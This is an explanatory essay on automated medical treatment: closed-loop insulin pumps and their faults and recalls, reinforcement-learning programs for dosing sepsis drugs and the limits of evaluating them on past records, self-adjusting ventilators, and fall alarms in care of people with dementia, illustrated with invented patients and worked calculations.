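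The evidence is more limited for type 1 diabetes. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents used an open-source program in three ways, for three days each: counting carbohydrates, roughly describing each meal, and entering nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% for all three. This is encouraging for people who dislike counting carbohydrates, but the study was too small to detect a modest difference, and camp routines differ considerably from those of a school week.

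### When the usual target is wrong

A glucose sensor can't detect that Lena is about to go running. If it reads 150 and she has 1.5 units of insulin active, she would normally end up at 90, because each unit lowers her glucose by 40. If running raises that effect to 60 per unit, she ends up at 60. Stopping the pump at the start of the run won't prevent this, because the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. She has to raise her target well beforehand, which gives the system information it has no other way to get. Ben's assessor would have done the same if the form had let her record his bad days.

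Users have several controls of this kind. *Closed-loop therapy* reports that people can adjust their glucose target, and that some systems can deliver more or less insulin during exercise or illness. Illness needs the user's judgement because an infection usually raises glucose, but someone who can't keep food down may need less insulin than usual. According to Close Concerns' *Tandem announces US launch of Control-IQ+*, Tandem's update also lets people set a temporary background rate while the automation stays on. Even CamAPS HX, a fully closed loop, has "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons. In the trial that *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* draws on, the researchers told 24 teenagers not to press them routinely.

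The company owner in Mol's study could use such a control to raise his glucose target before driving to see a client and lower it again at home.

Doctors aim for lower glucose than usual during pregnancy because high levels can harm the baby. A pregnant woman whose sensor read 160 all day would score 100% on the trials' measure, but her obstetrician would be worried. Di Molfetta's team excluded trials in pregnant women, reasoning that their insulin treatment may not reflect usual practice.

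Makers limit how low a glucose target the patient can set. Suppose Lena wants a target of 90 mg/dL and her pump allows nothing below 110. If the sensor reads 25 too high, a target of 110 will keep her true level at 85, while a target of 90 will keep it at 65. That risk is a good reason for the limit. But Lena may know her own lows well, the risk is mostly hers, and a lower target takes no insulin from anyone else.

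Lena may be able to get around the limit by entering a snack she hasn't eaten, so that the pump gives her extra insulin. An assessor who adjusted Joan's answers to lift her over a threshold would be doing much the same thing. But Lena's false entry takes effect within the hour, and it leaves a meal she never ate in her records, so a doctor who later uses them to adjust her settings will be working from bad data. Setting a lower target in the program would be safer than pursuing one through false entries.

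Lena can also switch to manual mode and choose the doses herself, or stop the pump. Unlike Anna with her home-care hours, she can refuse the treatment on offer and get a different one. But she then has to check her glucose, calculate each dose and get up in the night if necessary, because without insulin from some source she would become dangerously ill.

### How well people supervise

The FDA warns in its guidance that people who rely on automation may watch it less, know less about what it is doing, and lose the skills they need to take over. The warning is mainly about clinicians, but it may apply more strongly to patients, who have to supervise their pumps for years without the break a nurse gets at the end of a shift. A teenager who has worn an automated pump since primary school may never have worked out a dose alone.

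Hypoglycaemia can leave patients unable to decide just when a decision is most needed. At 45 mg/dL, Lena may be too confused to understand the alarm or find the sugar in her bag, though she will be able to decide again half an hour after somebody gives her juice. Designers can't treat her as fully in charge during a low. This is a good argument for letting the program cut insulin by itself when it forecasts a low, and for alerting someone else if she doesn't respond.

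Still, the automated systems have not needed constant intervention. People in the 2025 type 2 trial spent 93% of the time in automated mode, and a third of them were 65 or older. Most of the studies in Di Molfetta's analysis that assessed users' experience found similar or better satisfaction with automation, though one found that it increased the fear of hypoglycaemia.

### When the sensor fails

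A closed loop can't adjust insulin without a sensor reading. In its guidance, FDA asks makers to plan a fallback mode, which the device enters when it detects a fault. In FDA's example, when a sensor disconnects, the device can notify the user and keep delivering the drug at a preset level. For an insulin pump, that means roughly the background dose an ordinary pump would give. This won't cover Lena's lunch, but it keeps some insulin flowing until she takes over.

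Under the guidance, makers should also consider how long people take to respond and what they need to know when they do. The device should show why the mode changed and how much drug it has already given. When automation resumes, the device should prompt the user to report any doses she gave herself in the meantime. If Lena injects 2 units with a pen while the sensor is out and doesn't record them, the program will restart without counting that insulin, even though it will lower her glucose by another 80.

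Gaps in the sensor readings can cause dosing errors after they end. ItsRecalled, a site that republishes government recall data, describes a defect in version 7.9 of Tandem's pump software. If the pump lost contact with the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software could misjudge the trend and give too much or too little insulin. The FDA put this recall in Class I, its most serious category.

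Suppose Lena's glucose was 270 before a half-hour gap in readings and 210 after it. It is falling by 2 points a minute, so she may need no extra insulin. If the software mistakenly calculated a rise, it could give her more insulin, and the pump would show this as an ordinary correction. She could catch the mistake with a finger-prick test, but most users would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

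AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes another software defect, which could trigger an unexpected correction dose in pumps paired with a particular sensor. Tandem began that recall in August 2025, according to PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology, Control-IQ+ technology* (2025). The defect could cause hypoglycaemia, but the recall was Class II, one level below Class I.

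### False alarms and lost insulin

In several of the other recalls, pumps delivered too little insulin or none. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps wrongly detected a blockage in the tube. The pump then sounded an alarm and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. It asked customers to stop using certain pumps and issued new instructions for the rest.

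Stopping the pump loses little if the blockage is real, since the insulin wasn't getting through anyway, but a false alarm interrupts delivery that was working. During the day Lena might restart the pump in a minute, but if she sleeps through the alarm she could go without insulin until morning. If the alarm has already been wrong twice that night, she may well silence it and go back to sleep. When a pump is designed to stay off until a person confirms that all is well, overnight treatment depends on that person waking and responding.

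An earlier fault caused the Mobi's software to detect a motor failure that hadn't happened. MedTech Dive reports that this stopped insulin delivery and that Tandem linked it to four serious injuries. The FDA told users who received the alert to switch to a backup method of insulin delivery and keep checking their blood sugar. In 2024 a Tandem phone app repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery. The FDA announced a Class I recall, and Cardiovascular Business reports that the software caused 224 injuries. Some users still had the problem after installing an update, according to the FDA, and Tandem released another version that August.

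Engineers often treat "off" as the safe state for a faulty machine. That works for a saw, and for an insulin pump while glucose is falling. But when glucose is normal or rising, a pump that switches itself off can endanger someone with type 1 diabetes by leaving them without insulin.

Ordinary mechanical faults can also leave the loop working from wrong information. In 2026 Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pump, warned that about 7 million of its disposable pods came from lots in which the tubing might have a small tear. Insulin could leak onto the skin, sometimes unnoticed. The company knew of 24 serious events, including hospital admissions and ketoacidosis, but no deaths. Fierce Biotech's *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault* reports that Insulet expected to spend up to $50 million on the correction.

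In an automated system, a leak affects the calculation as well as the dose. If Lena's pump sends out 1.5 units and 1 unit ends up on her skin, the program still counts 1.5 as active. It then overestimates how far her glucose will fall, and its limit on active insulin may hold back the dose she needs. As a partial remedy, FDA's guidance suggests warning the user when the device has been delivering at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

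These counts don't show how risky automated pumps are overall, because that would require knowing how many people used each model and for how long. Some of the faults had nothing to do with automation, since the Omnipod correction included pods that work without it. To judge the automation, researchers would also need to know how many of the same people would have come to harm with injections or an ordinary pump. The trials are better evidence on this comparison, and few severe events occurred in either group, but a few hundred people over a few months are not enough to reveal a fault that affects one pump in ten thousand.

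### Who may write the program

Patients built some of the first working systems. The Hospitalist (2022) describes how Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote a program that connected an older pump to a glucose sensor before companies sold anything similar. They published the code in 2015, and thousands of people worldwide have since used open-source systems.

An open-source user who wants a glucose target of 90 mg/dL can change the program to allow it. She also decides how aggressively it corrects high readings and whether she enters meals. A commercial user can do these things only as far as the maker permits. The disagreement is partly about safety and partly about who defines good care for an adult. For an adult with capacity, Mol's account of patients and doctors adjusting a target through experience seems to favour the open-source user. It is less helpful for a seven-year-old,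 who bears the consequences of the settings their parents choose.

FDA is mostly concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. In its guidance, FDA expects a manufacturer to test the whole device under faults, track changes in parts made by other companies, and record enough data to trace the cause of an injury. If a sensor company alters its software, a pump maker should check that the loop still works. With a home-built system, volunteers and the user have to do that check. Tandem could write to its customers about the Mobi, but there may be no list of the people who downloaded a free program.

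The lack of approval also affects ordinary appointments. ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) says that doctors have to be willing to learn from their patients and support them. Some patients may like this, but those with unwilling doctors have to find help elsewhere.

The evidence gives regulators little reason to dismiss the open-source systems as amateur work. Martin de Bock, who led CREATE, told AJMC that the trial had shown a "safe and effective technology". That is a strong conclusion to draw from an automated group of 44 people, and Lewis was one of the researchers, but a public health research body in New Zealand funded the trial, which was randomised. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who had set up Loop, another home-built system.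 Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The study had no comparison group, and people who install such a system themselves are probably unusually keen to manage their diabetes.

*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared young people in British Columbia who used open-source systems with others who used a Tandem pump. The two groups had similar glucose results. Families had chosen their own systems, so the study can't show that any particular child would do equally well on either.

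These studies also provide little evidence about a version that one user has just altered. CREATE tested a specific modified program, and the researchers at the adolescents' camp locked theirs. Once Lena lowers the target or removes a limit on active insulin, she can no longer rely on the trial results in the same way. She could reduce the danger by changing one setting at a time and comparing her lows over several weeks, which is roughly what a careful doctor would do with her.

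According to *Closed-loop therapy*, regulators have approved one system based on Loop, though it was not yet on sale when the review appeared. Its users would have a manufacturer that must investigate faults and warn them. The manufacturer would presumably also fix the range of glucose targets, so someone who began using Loop to set a target below a company's limit might have to choose between the approved version and her current one.

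## Automated treatment of intensive care patients

Lena can raise her glucose target before a run or switch her pump off. Many patients in intensive care can't adjust or stop their treatment because they are sedated, confused or unconscious. Suppose Martin, who is 71, has sepsis from pneumonia, meaning his body's response to the infection is damaging his organs. Doctors have sedated him, and a ventilator is breathing for him. He can't tell anyone that a treatment hurts or that he would never have agreed to it.

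Two kinds of automation might help to treat Martin. Researchers have built programs that learn from earlier patients' records and suggest drug doses to the doctor, and manufacturers sell ventilators that adjust themselves. The dosing programs have the more ambitious goal of keeping Martin alive, but almost all the evidence for them comes from old records. The ventilators are designed only to keep his oxygen and breathing within limits, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials.

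### Learning doses from past patients

Sepsis can lower blood pressure until the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, describes the traditional method. Doctors aim for an average pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stop helping, and then start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. But one target doesn't suit every patient, and doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors.

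In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn the right balance of treatments for sepsis from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. Their program, the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the series of actions with the highest total reward. A program learning a game this way can lose millions of times without harming anyone, but it could not be allowed to experiment on patients, so the AI Clinician learned from what doctors had already done.

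The researchers cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks, covering up to three days. Each block held 48 facts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and software sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, or states. Fluid and vasopressor each had five levels, including none, which made 25 possible treatments in each block. Points depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, with 100 earned for survival and 100 lost for death.

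The program counted how often each treatment moved patients from one state to another, and used the counts to work out what each treatment was worth:

value of a treatment = sum over next states of [chance of that state × (any reward there + 0.99 × value of that state)]

Suppose one treatment gives Martin a 70% chance of reaching a state worth 60 points and a 30% chance of reaching one worth −40. Its value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40), or 29.7. Another treatment gives him even odds of the same two states, so its value is 9.9, and the program recommends the first. Each state's value depends on the states that may follow it, so the program repeats the calculation until the values settle. The researchers left out any transition they had seen fewer than five times, so the program would avoid treatments that doctors rarely gave.

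Komorowski and colleagues tested the program on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. It would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. They estimated that the program's choices would earn an average of 84.5 points and the doctors' choices 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the program's.

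### How old records can flatter a policy

No patient in those records was treated by the program, so the 84.5 is an estimate. The researchers calculated it with importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done:

weight = product over all blocks of (program's chance of choosing the treatment given ÷ doctors' chance of choosing it)

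An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose someone proposes never giving vasopressors and tests the idea on the records of 1,000 past patients who each faced a single decision.

| | Patients | Got vasopressors | Of those, died | Got none | Of those, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 600 | 60 | 3 | 540 | 27 |
| Very ill | 400 | 390 | 156 | 10 | 2 |

Altogether, 188 patients (18.8%) died. Among the 550 who got no vasopressors, 29 (5.3%) died. Nearly all of those 550 were less ill to begin with, so their lower death rate is weak evidence for the proposal.

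Weighting is meant to correct for this. Doctors withheld the drug from 540 of the 600 less ill patients, so each of the 540 counts as about 1.1 people. They withheld it from only 10 of the 400 very ill patients, so each of the 10 counts as 40 people. With these weights, the forecast is 30 deaths among the less ill and 80 among the very ill, or 110 in all, so the proposal still appears to save 78 lives.

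Doctors may have had a good reason to treat those ten differently, perhaps signs of recovery that they saw at the bedside but nobody recorded. Statisticians call this problem confounding. If 60% of the other 390 would have died without the drug, the proposal would have led to 266 deaths, 78 more than the doctors' choices, whereas the forecast was 78 fewer. The forecast is also fragile, because one more death among the ten would have raised it by 40 deaths.

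Real patients need many decisions, so doctors rarely agree with a program on all of them. If doctors agreed with it 70% of the time, they would agree at all of 14 decisions for only about 7 patients in 1,000. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar program on the Boston records and found almost exactly that proportion, with an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients counting towards its score. Those patients were also atypical, staying for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for everyone. By one method of estimation, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored best.

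Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who led the AI Clinician project with others, had helped write that critique, so they knew the problem well. In their own test they assumed the program would choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments the rest of the time. This stops a single disagreement from reducing a patient's weight to zero. But if the other treatments share the 1% evenly, each disagreement still divides the top of the fraction by about 2,400, so most patients whose doctors disagreed with the program would count for very little.

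The score of 84.5 is also hard to believe. Even if later rewards counted in full, it would imply a death rate below 8% in a group where 16.4% of patients died. Rewards shrink by 1% with each block, and the Boston patients averaged about 14 blocks. If the test patients were similar, no policy could have averaged much more than 87 points, and a score of 84.5 would mean that fewer than 2% died. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor are unlikely to save that many people.

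### Objections and the reply

Doctors treat nearly all of the sickest patients aggressively, and many of those patients die anyway. Gottesman and colleagues found that programs trained on records of this care tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sick, because doctors had rarely tried it and the records showed no bad results from it. The AI Clinician's minimum of five examples guards against the most extreme cases of this error. A later paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions had matched the program's preferred treatment. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, doctors had chosen the program's preferred treatment 5% of the time or less.

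A program's advice also depends on how researchers sort patients into states. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point. The resulting programs agreed with the original one on just 26% of treatments, and a doctor would be right to ignore advice that varied for this reason.

The finding that patients did best when doctors came close to the program's doses is weaker evidence for the program than it sounds. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own program, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. All three dipped in the same place. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that gives mostly small doses will appear to match the treatment survivors received.

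Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined what such a program would do to individual patients. They built their own version from 5,366 patients and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, built from far fewer patients, and that one odd patient on a graph proved little. They also argued that the no-drug policy scored well only because the method had discarded everyone who received a drug. The AI Clinician couldn't benefit in this way, they said, because it gave more vasopressors than doctors did.

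The reply is right that the AI Clinician doesn't simply pick out untreated patients. But any policy's results can look better than they should if the patients whose doctors agreed with it differed in ways that nobody recorded, and this can happen even when the policy recommends more of a drug. The better defence is that the system's inventors never claimed it was ready for patients and called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device.

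### What the survival reward leaves out

Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to give more weight to dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that in several trials, treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had led to worse survival. They wrote that they chose 90-day survival because it "is what matters to patients".

Survival is a better objective than blood pressure, but it isn't all that matters to patients. Martin would score 100 points if he were alive after 90 days, whether he was back in his garden or in a nursing home and no longer recognised his wife. Three weeks of pain and delirium before then would not lower the score. A designer could add a term for disability, if hospitals followed patients long enough to record it, but would then have to decide how many points to deduct for memory loss. Some people would accept almost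 any disability to stay alive and others would not, so no single number could be right for both.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that researchers should test how much a program's advice depends on such choices. If small changes to the reward produce very different advice, Zhao writes, the researchers have found a problem with the reward rather than the best treatment.

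### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat low blood pressure in septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if the pressure stays low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on data from 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then compared its choices with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients in other hospitals.

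| | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from the start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital when their doctors' choices matched the program's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). They also had about half the odds of needing a kidney machine. CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presented this association as causal, but the article also quoted Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor, who said the study did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

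She seems right. The researchers estimated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of matching the program and the risk of death by a little over 45%. The records didn't include where the infection was or how soon doctors had dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess, and differences of that size are plausible. The link with mortality also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks, and again when they gave every part of the reward equal weight.

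The reward's design may favour vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, blood lactate, a score for organ failure, and the norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so if the program earned points for a lower norepinephrine dose, as it presumably did, it earned some points for giving vasopressin whether or not the patient benefited. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test the program's timing, which could still turn out to be right.

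HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials first. Such a trial could show the advice to a randomly chosen half of the doctors and compare their patients' survival and recovery with those of the other doctors' patients.

The AI Clinician has moved slowly in that direction. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for running the software live in four intensive care units to test whether it works reliably with real hospital data. The study does not test whether patients do better. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry for the follow-up, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes another observational study and lists it as not yet enrolling.

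Hospitals may lack the data that the AI Clinician needs. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an attempt to apply it to sepsis patients in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of these patients had complete data by the sixth hour, when doctors would already have made many important decisions.

### A ventilator that adjusts itself

A mechanical ventilator can injure the lungs and weaken the breathing muscles. Staff adjust it from time to time, but according to Critical Care Reviews, a patient may drift outside the intended limits or get more support than necessary between adjustments. INTELLiVENT-ASV, made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, is a closed-loop system meant to prevent this. One sensor estimates the oxygen in the patient's blood and another measures the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out. The machine then adjusts the oxygen supply, pressure and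 amount of ventilation to keep the readings within target ranges, which depend partly on the lung condition the doctor has selected.

The machine still needs people to take over sometimes. In *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013) studied 100 patients and counted safety events, sensor failures and the times doctors had to switch to a conventional mode. One co-author was from Hamilton. If the probe slips off Martin's finger, the machine loses its oxygen reading and, like Lena's pump, needs a fallback mode. Unlike Lena, he has a nurse awake and close by.

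*Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* describes a randomised study of 24 people with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Over 48 hours, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments with the automated mode and 17 without it. Patients' oxygen was in the best range 78% of the time with automation and 44% without. But the automated mode also gave slightly larger breaths (7.9 ml/kg compared with 7.2), which a doctor could not have detected from the oxygen reading alone. Doctors try to keep breaths small in these patients because large ones can damage the lungs further.

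The ACTiVE trial was much larger. In *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, Sinnige, Buiteman-Kruizinga and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,514 adults in seven Dutch and Swiss units to automated or conventional ventilation and analysed 1,201 of them. Patients were alive and off the ventilator for a median of 16.7 of the first 28 days with automation and 16.3 without (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06), a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths and lengths of stay didn't differ either.

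Automation improved the quality of ventilation. Dangerously low oxygen and high carbon dioxide were also less common, though these differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The machine therefore met its targets better, but patients did not leave the ventilator any sooner. Leaving out 313 people could have biased the comparison if the reasons were related to their treatment, but the main result does not suggest that the researchers missed a large benefit.

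The comparison group got very good care because staff in both groups followed standard protocols for ventilation, sedation and weaning. A closed loop might help more in a hospital where one nurse looks after several ventilated patients. It might also be worth using just because it saves work. *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a protocol for a trial in patients who have had heart surgery, includes both staff workload and the quality of breathing among its outcomes.

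### Who would notice a mistake

The ventilator acts without prior approval, so its mistakes affect Martin immediately. But if it gives him too little oxygen, the monitor will usually show it within minutes, an alarm will sound, and a nurse can change the setting.

A dosing program leaves the decision to Martin's doctor, who would surely reject advice to withhold vasopressors if his blood pressure were collapsing. Advice to give 30% more than she had planned is harder to judge. She has the program because its recommendations might be better than her own judgment, so her disagreement doesn't show that it is wrong. Martin's blood pressure will respond to the larger dose within minutes, but the program is designed to improve his chances of being alive in 90 days. If he dies in the third week, nobody will be able to tell whether that dose contributed. Only a comparison of many patients could reveal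 the fault, and by then the program might have advised on thousands.

The ventilator's alarms can signal that Martin's oxygen has left the target range, but not that the range is wrong for him. Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide if they get too much oxygen, so their doctors aim lower. If Martin has such a disease but nobody has entered it into the ventilator, the machine may hold his oxygen at the usual level without setting off an oxygen alarm. His carbon dioxide reading or a blood test might reveal the mistake, but someone would have to ask why his carbon dioxide was rising.

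Quick feedback is available mainly for proxies such as oxygen levels and blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues had good reason to distrust these proxies. The ACTiVE trial provides another, since better readings did not get patients off the ventilator sooner. A hospital that uses either kind of system therefore needs alarms to catch sudden failures, and trials or at least careful long-term comparisons to catch slow ones.

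### Consent and comfort care

Because Martin lacks capacity, doctors in England would treat him in his best interests. They should ask his wife what he would have wanted, but she can't consent or refuse on his behalf unless he or a court has given her that authority. In much of the United States, a close relative can decide for the patient and should choose what the patient would have chosen. In both countries, a valid refusal he made while he had capacity generally binds his doctors.

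None of this is in the AI Clinician's reward, which goes up if Martin survives and down if he dies. His wife might agree to three days of full treatment and then another discussion, a common arrangement in intensive care, but the program cannot represent that agreement. If the discussion ends in a decision to keep him comfortable and let him die, the program's advice becomes useless, because it can recommend only fluids and vasopressors and would go on recommending them to keep him alive.

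Komorowski and colleagues partly dealt with this by excluding patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. They identified these patients as people who had received vasopressors, had stopped them by the end of the recorded period, and had died within the next 24 hours. This rule would miss a patient whose family and doctors agreed to stop treatment on the tenth day. The program would still deduct 100 points for his death and count it against the doses he got at the beginning, even if those doses were right.

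The live test in British hospitals excluded patients who were "not for full active care", according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry. This is the safer approach, because doctors who know the patient decide whether the program applies to him. The study also excluded people who had opted out of letting researchers use their data, but it didn't require patients' consent. Not requiring consent is reasonable for a purely observational test, but this would need to be reconsidered once the program's advice began to change anyone's treatment.

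Removing a refused treatment from the program's list of options would be simpler and safer than building the refusal into the reward as a penalty. Suppose Martin has refused a treatment in advance and the program loses 50 points for recommending it. If the treatment would raise his chance of survival from 20% to 60%, the expected reward rises by 80 points, so the program recommends it anyway. A penalty above 200 points would outweigh any possible gain in survival in this example, but Zhao warns that optimisation can trade away penalties, and argues that firm clinical exclusions should not exist only as large negative rewards. With either method, someone still has to find Martin's written refusal and enter it, and it may be at his home when he is admitted.

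A self-adjusting ventilator needs the same kind of instruction. If Martin's doctors decide to withdraw support gradually while they treat his breathlessness, his oxygen will fall and the machine may raise support again, so the doctors would have to switch off the automatic mode first. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they score trials. If they count days alive and off the ventilator, they record Martin's death as a bad result even if he had asked in advance for support to be withdrawn.

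## Robots, sensors and alarms for people who may refuse care

Unlike Martin, who can't object to his ventilator, many people with dementia can and do object to the devices around them. Suppose Frank is 82, has moderate dementia and lives in a nursing home. He gets up at about three most nights, sometimes to find the toilet and sometimes because he thinks he is late for work. He has fallen twice this year and once reached the main road in his slippers. The staff want to prevent a third fall and can choose from several devices that send an alert when he departs from the plan.

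### When Frank gets up at three

| Device | What sets it off | What happens next | What staff still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed or chair alarm | His weight leaves a pressure pad, or a cord clipped to his clothes comes loose | A sound, a light or a pager message | Whether he is steady, and what he wants |
| Room sensor | Something moves past an infrared detector | An alert to staff | Who moved |
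| Location tracker | His tag crosses a boundary | An alert with his position; some systems also lock a door | Whether he is lost or out for a walk |
| Medicine dispenser | He leaves a dose in its compartment | Reminders, then an alert to a carer; some models lock the dose away | Whether he forgot, slept or refused |

A locked door stops Frank, while the other devices let him carry on until somebody arrives. The dispenser can't make him take anything. If the new tablets make him dizzy and he leaves them, it can only beep and report a missed dose, and a nurse then has to find out why. The dispenser's lock helps when he has forgotten that he already took the morning dose. Its log records only that tablets left the box, so if he pockets them every day, he will appear to be taking all of them.

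*How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies, about three-quarters of which involved pressure pads. An alarm can prevent a fall only if someone arrives in time, and Frank could be on the floor in ten seconds. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who weren't already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive.

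### Whether bed alarms prevent falls

*Effects of an intervention to increase bed alarm use to prevent falls* (Shorr, Chandler and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known trial of bed alarms. The researchers paired 16 nursing units in an American city hospital by their earlier fall rates, and randomly chose one of each pair to receive training and support in using alarms. The trial lasted 18 months and covered 27,672 patients. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians, the trained units used alarms on 64.41 of every 1,000 patient-days and the others on 1.79. The trained units did not have significantly fewer falls or injuries, and they physically restrained about as many patients as the others.

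This is weaker evidence against alarms than it looks, because even the trained units used them on only about 6% of patient-days. For example, if a unit had 100 falls a year, 20 of them among patients who would get alarms, preventing half of those 20 would cut the unit's total by only 10%, which a trial of this size could easily miss. In Medical Xpress' *Bed alarms not proven to prevent patient falls in hospitals, researchers say* (2012), David Oliver, a professor of medicine for older people, said the question was still open. The article suggested randomly assigning alarms to individual patients.

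Pu and colleagues instead tested reducing or removing alarms. Eighteen wards in Melbourne began with their usual practice. At randomly chosen dates, pairs of wards then switched either to using alarms for under 3% of patients or to using none. The trial covered 157,037 bed days.

| | Usual use | Reduced | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls per 1,000 bed days | 9.94 | 11.15 | 10.31 |
| Falls with injury per 1,000 bed days | 2.53 | 2.43 | 2.12 |
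| Adjusted difference in falls from usual use (95% confidence interval) | | 0.22 more (1.89 fewer to 2.34 more) | 0.90 more (2.41 fewer to 4.21 more) |

Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted on how many falls alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the nurses' time and the patients' lost sleep. It chose 2 per 1,000 bed days, about one every 17 days on a full 30-bed ward. Few institutions state so openly how much safety they would give up for other benefits, though no patients had a vote. By the trial's one-sided test, reducing alarm use narrowly met this standard. Eliminating alarms did not, because the data could not rule out an increase of as many as 3.68 falls per 1,000 bed days.

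Dilution is a problem here too, because elimination took alarms away from only about 10% of patients. If all 3.68 extra falls per 1,000 patient-days happened among them, that would be about 36 for every 1,000 days they spent in hospital. The trial is good evidence that busy wards can take alarms off many patients, but it can't show that nobody benefits from one. It also didn't test a complete ban. Nurses could still use an alarm when they judged it essential, and the "eliminated" wards recorded no alarms in only 29 of 45 ward-months.

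Other trials are inconclusive. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, the protocol for the Melbourne trial, cites a 2018 review that pooled two trials and estimated a relative risk of falling of 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 2.24. Alarms might therefore have cut the risk by more than half or more than doubled it. In a later trial of wearable sensors, more patients fell while the sensors were in use (odds ratio 1.54, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.61), possibly by chance. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, note that no randomised trial of alarms alone had shown a significant effect on falls.

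Hospitals have other reasons to keep using fall alarms. Since 2008 Medicare has refused to pay American hospitals for the costs of falls that happen there, and Stephen and colleagues found that nurses feared blame if a patient fell without an alarm. One hospital used alarms for every patient until staff had assessed them as safe to walk alone. In a study of 57 American hospitals, 36% of patients had alarms, and the unit's usual practice was a better predictor of who had one than the patient's own risk of falling.

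### What a count of falls leaves out

Suppose, using invented figures, that Frank walks for two hours a day and falls about once in every 100 hours of walking, or once every 50 days. The home then installs an alarm that sounds whenever he stands, and staff sit him back down, so he walks for only 20 minutes a day. After some months his legs weaken and he becomes three times as likely to fall in each hour of walking, so he falls about once every 100 days. The home would report a success because his falls have halved, but Frank has lost most of his walking and is much more likely to fall when he does walk.

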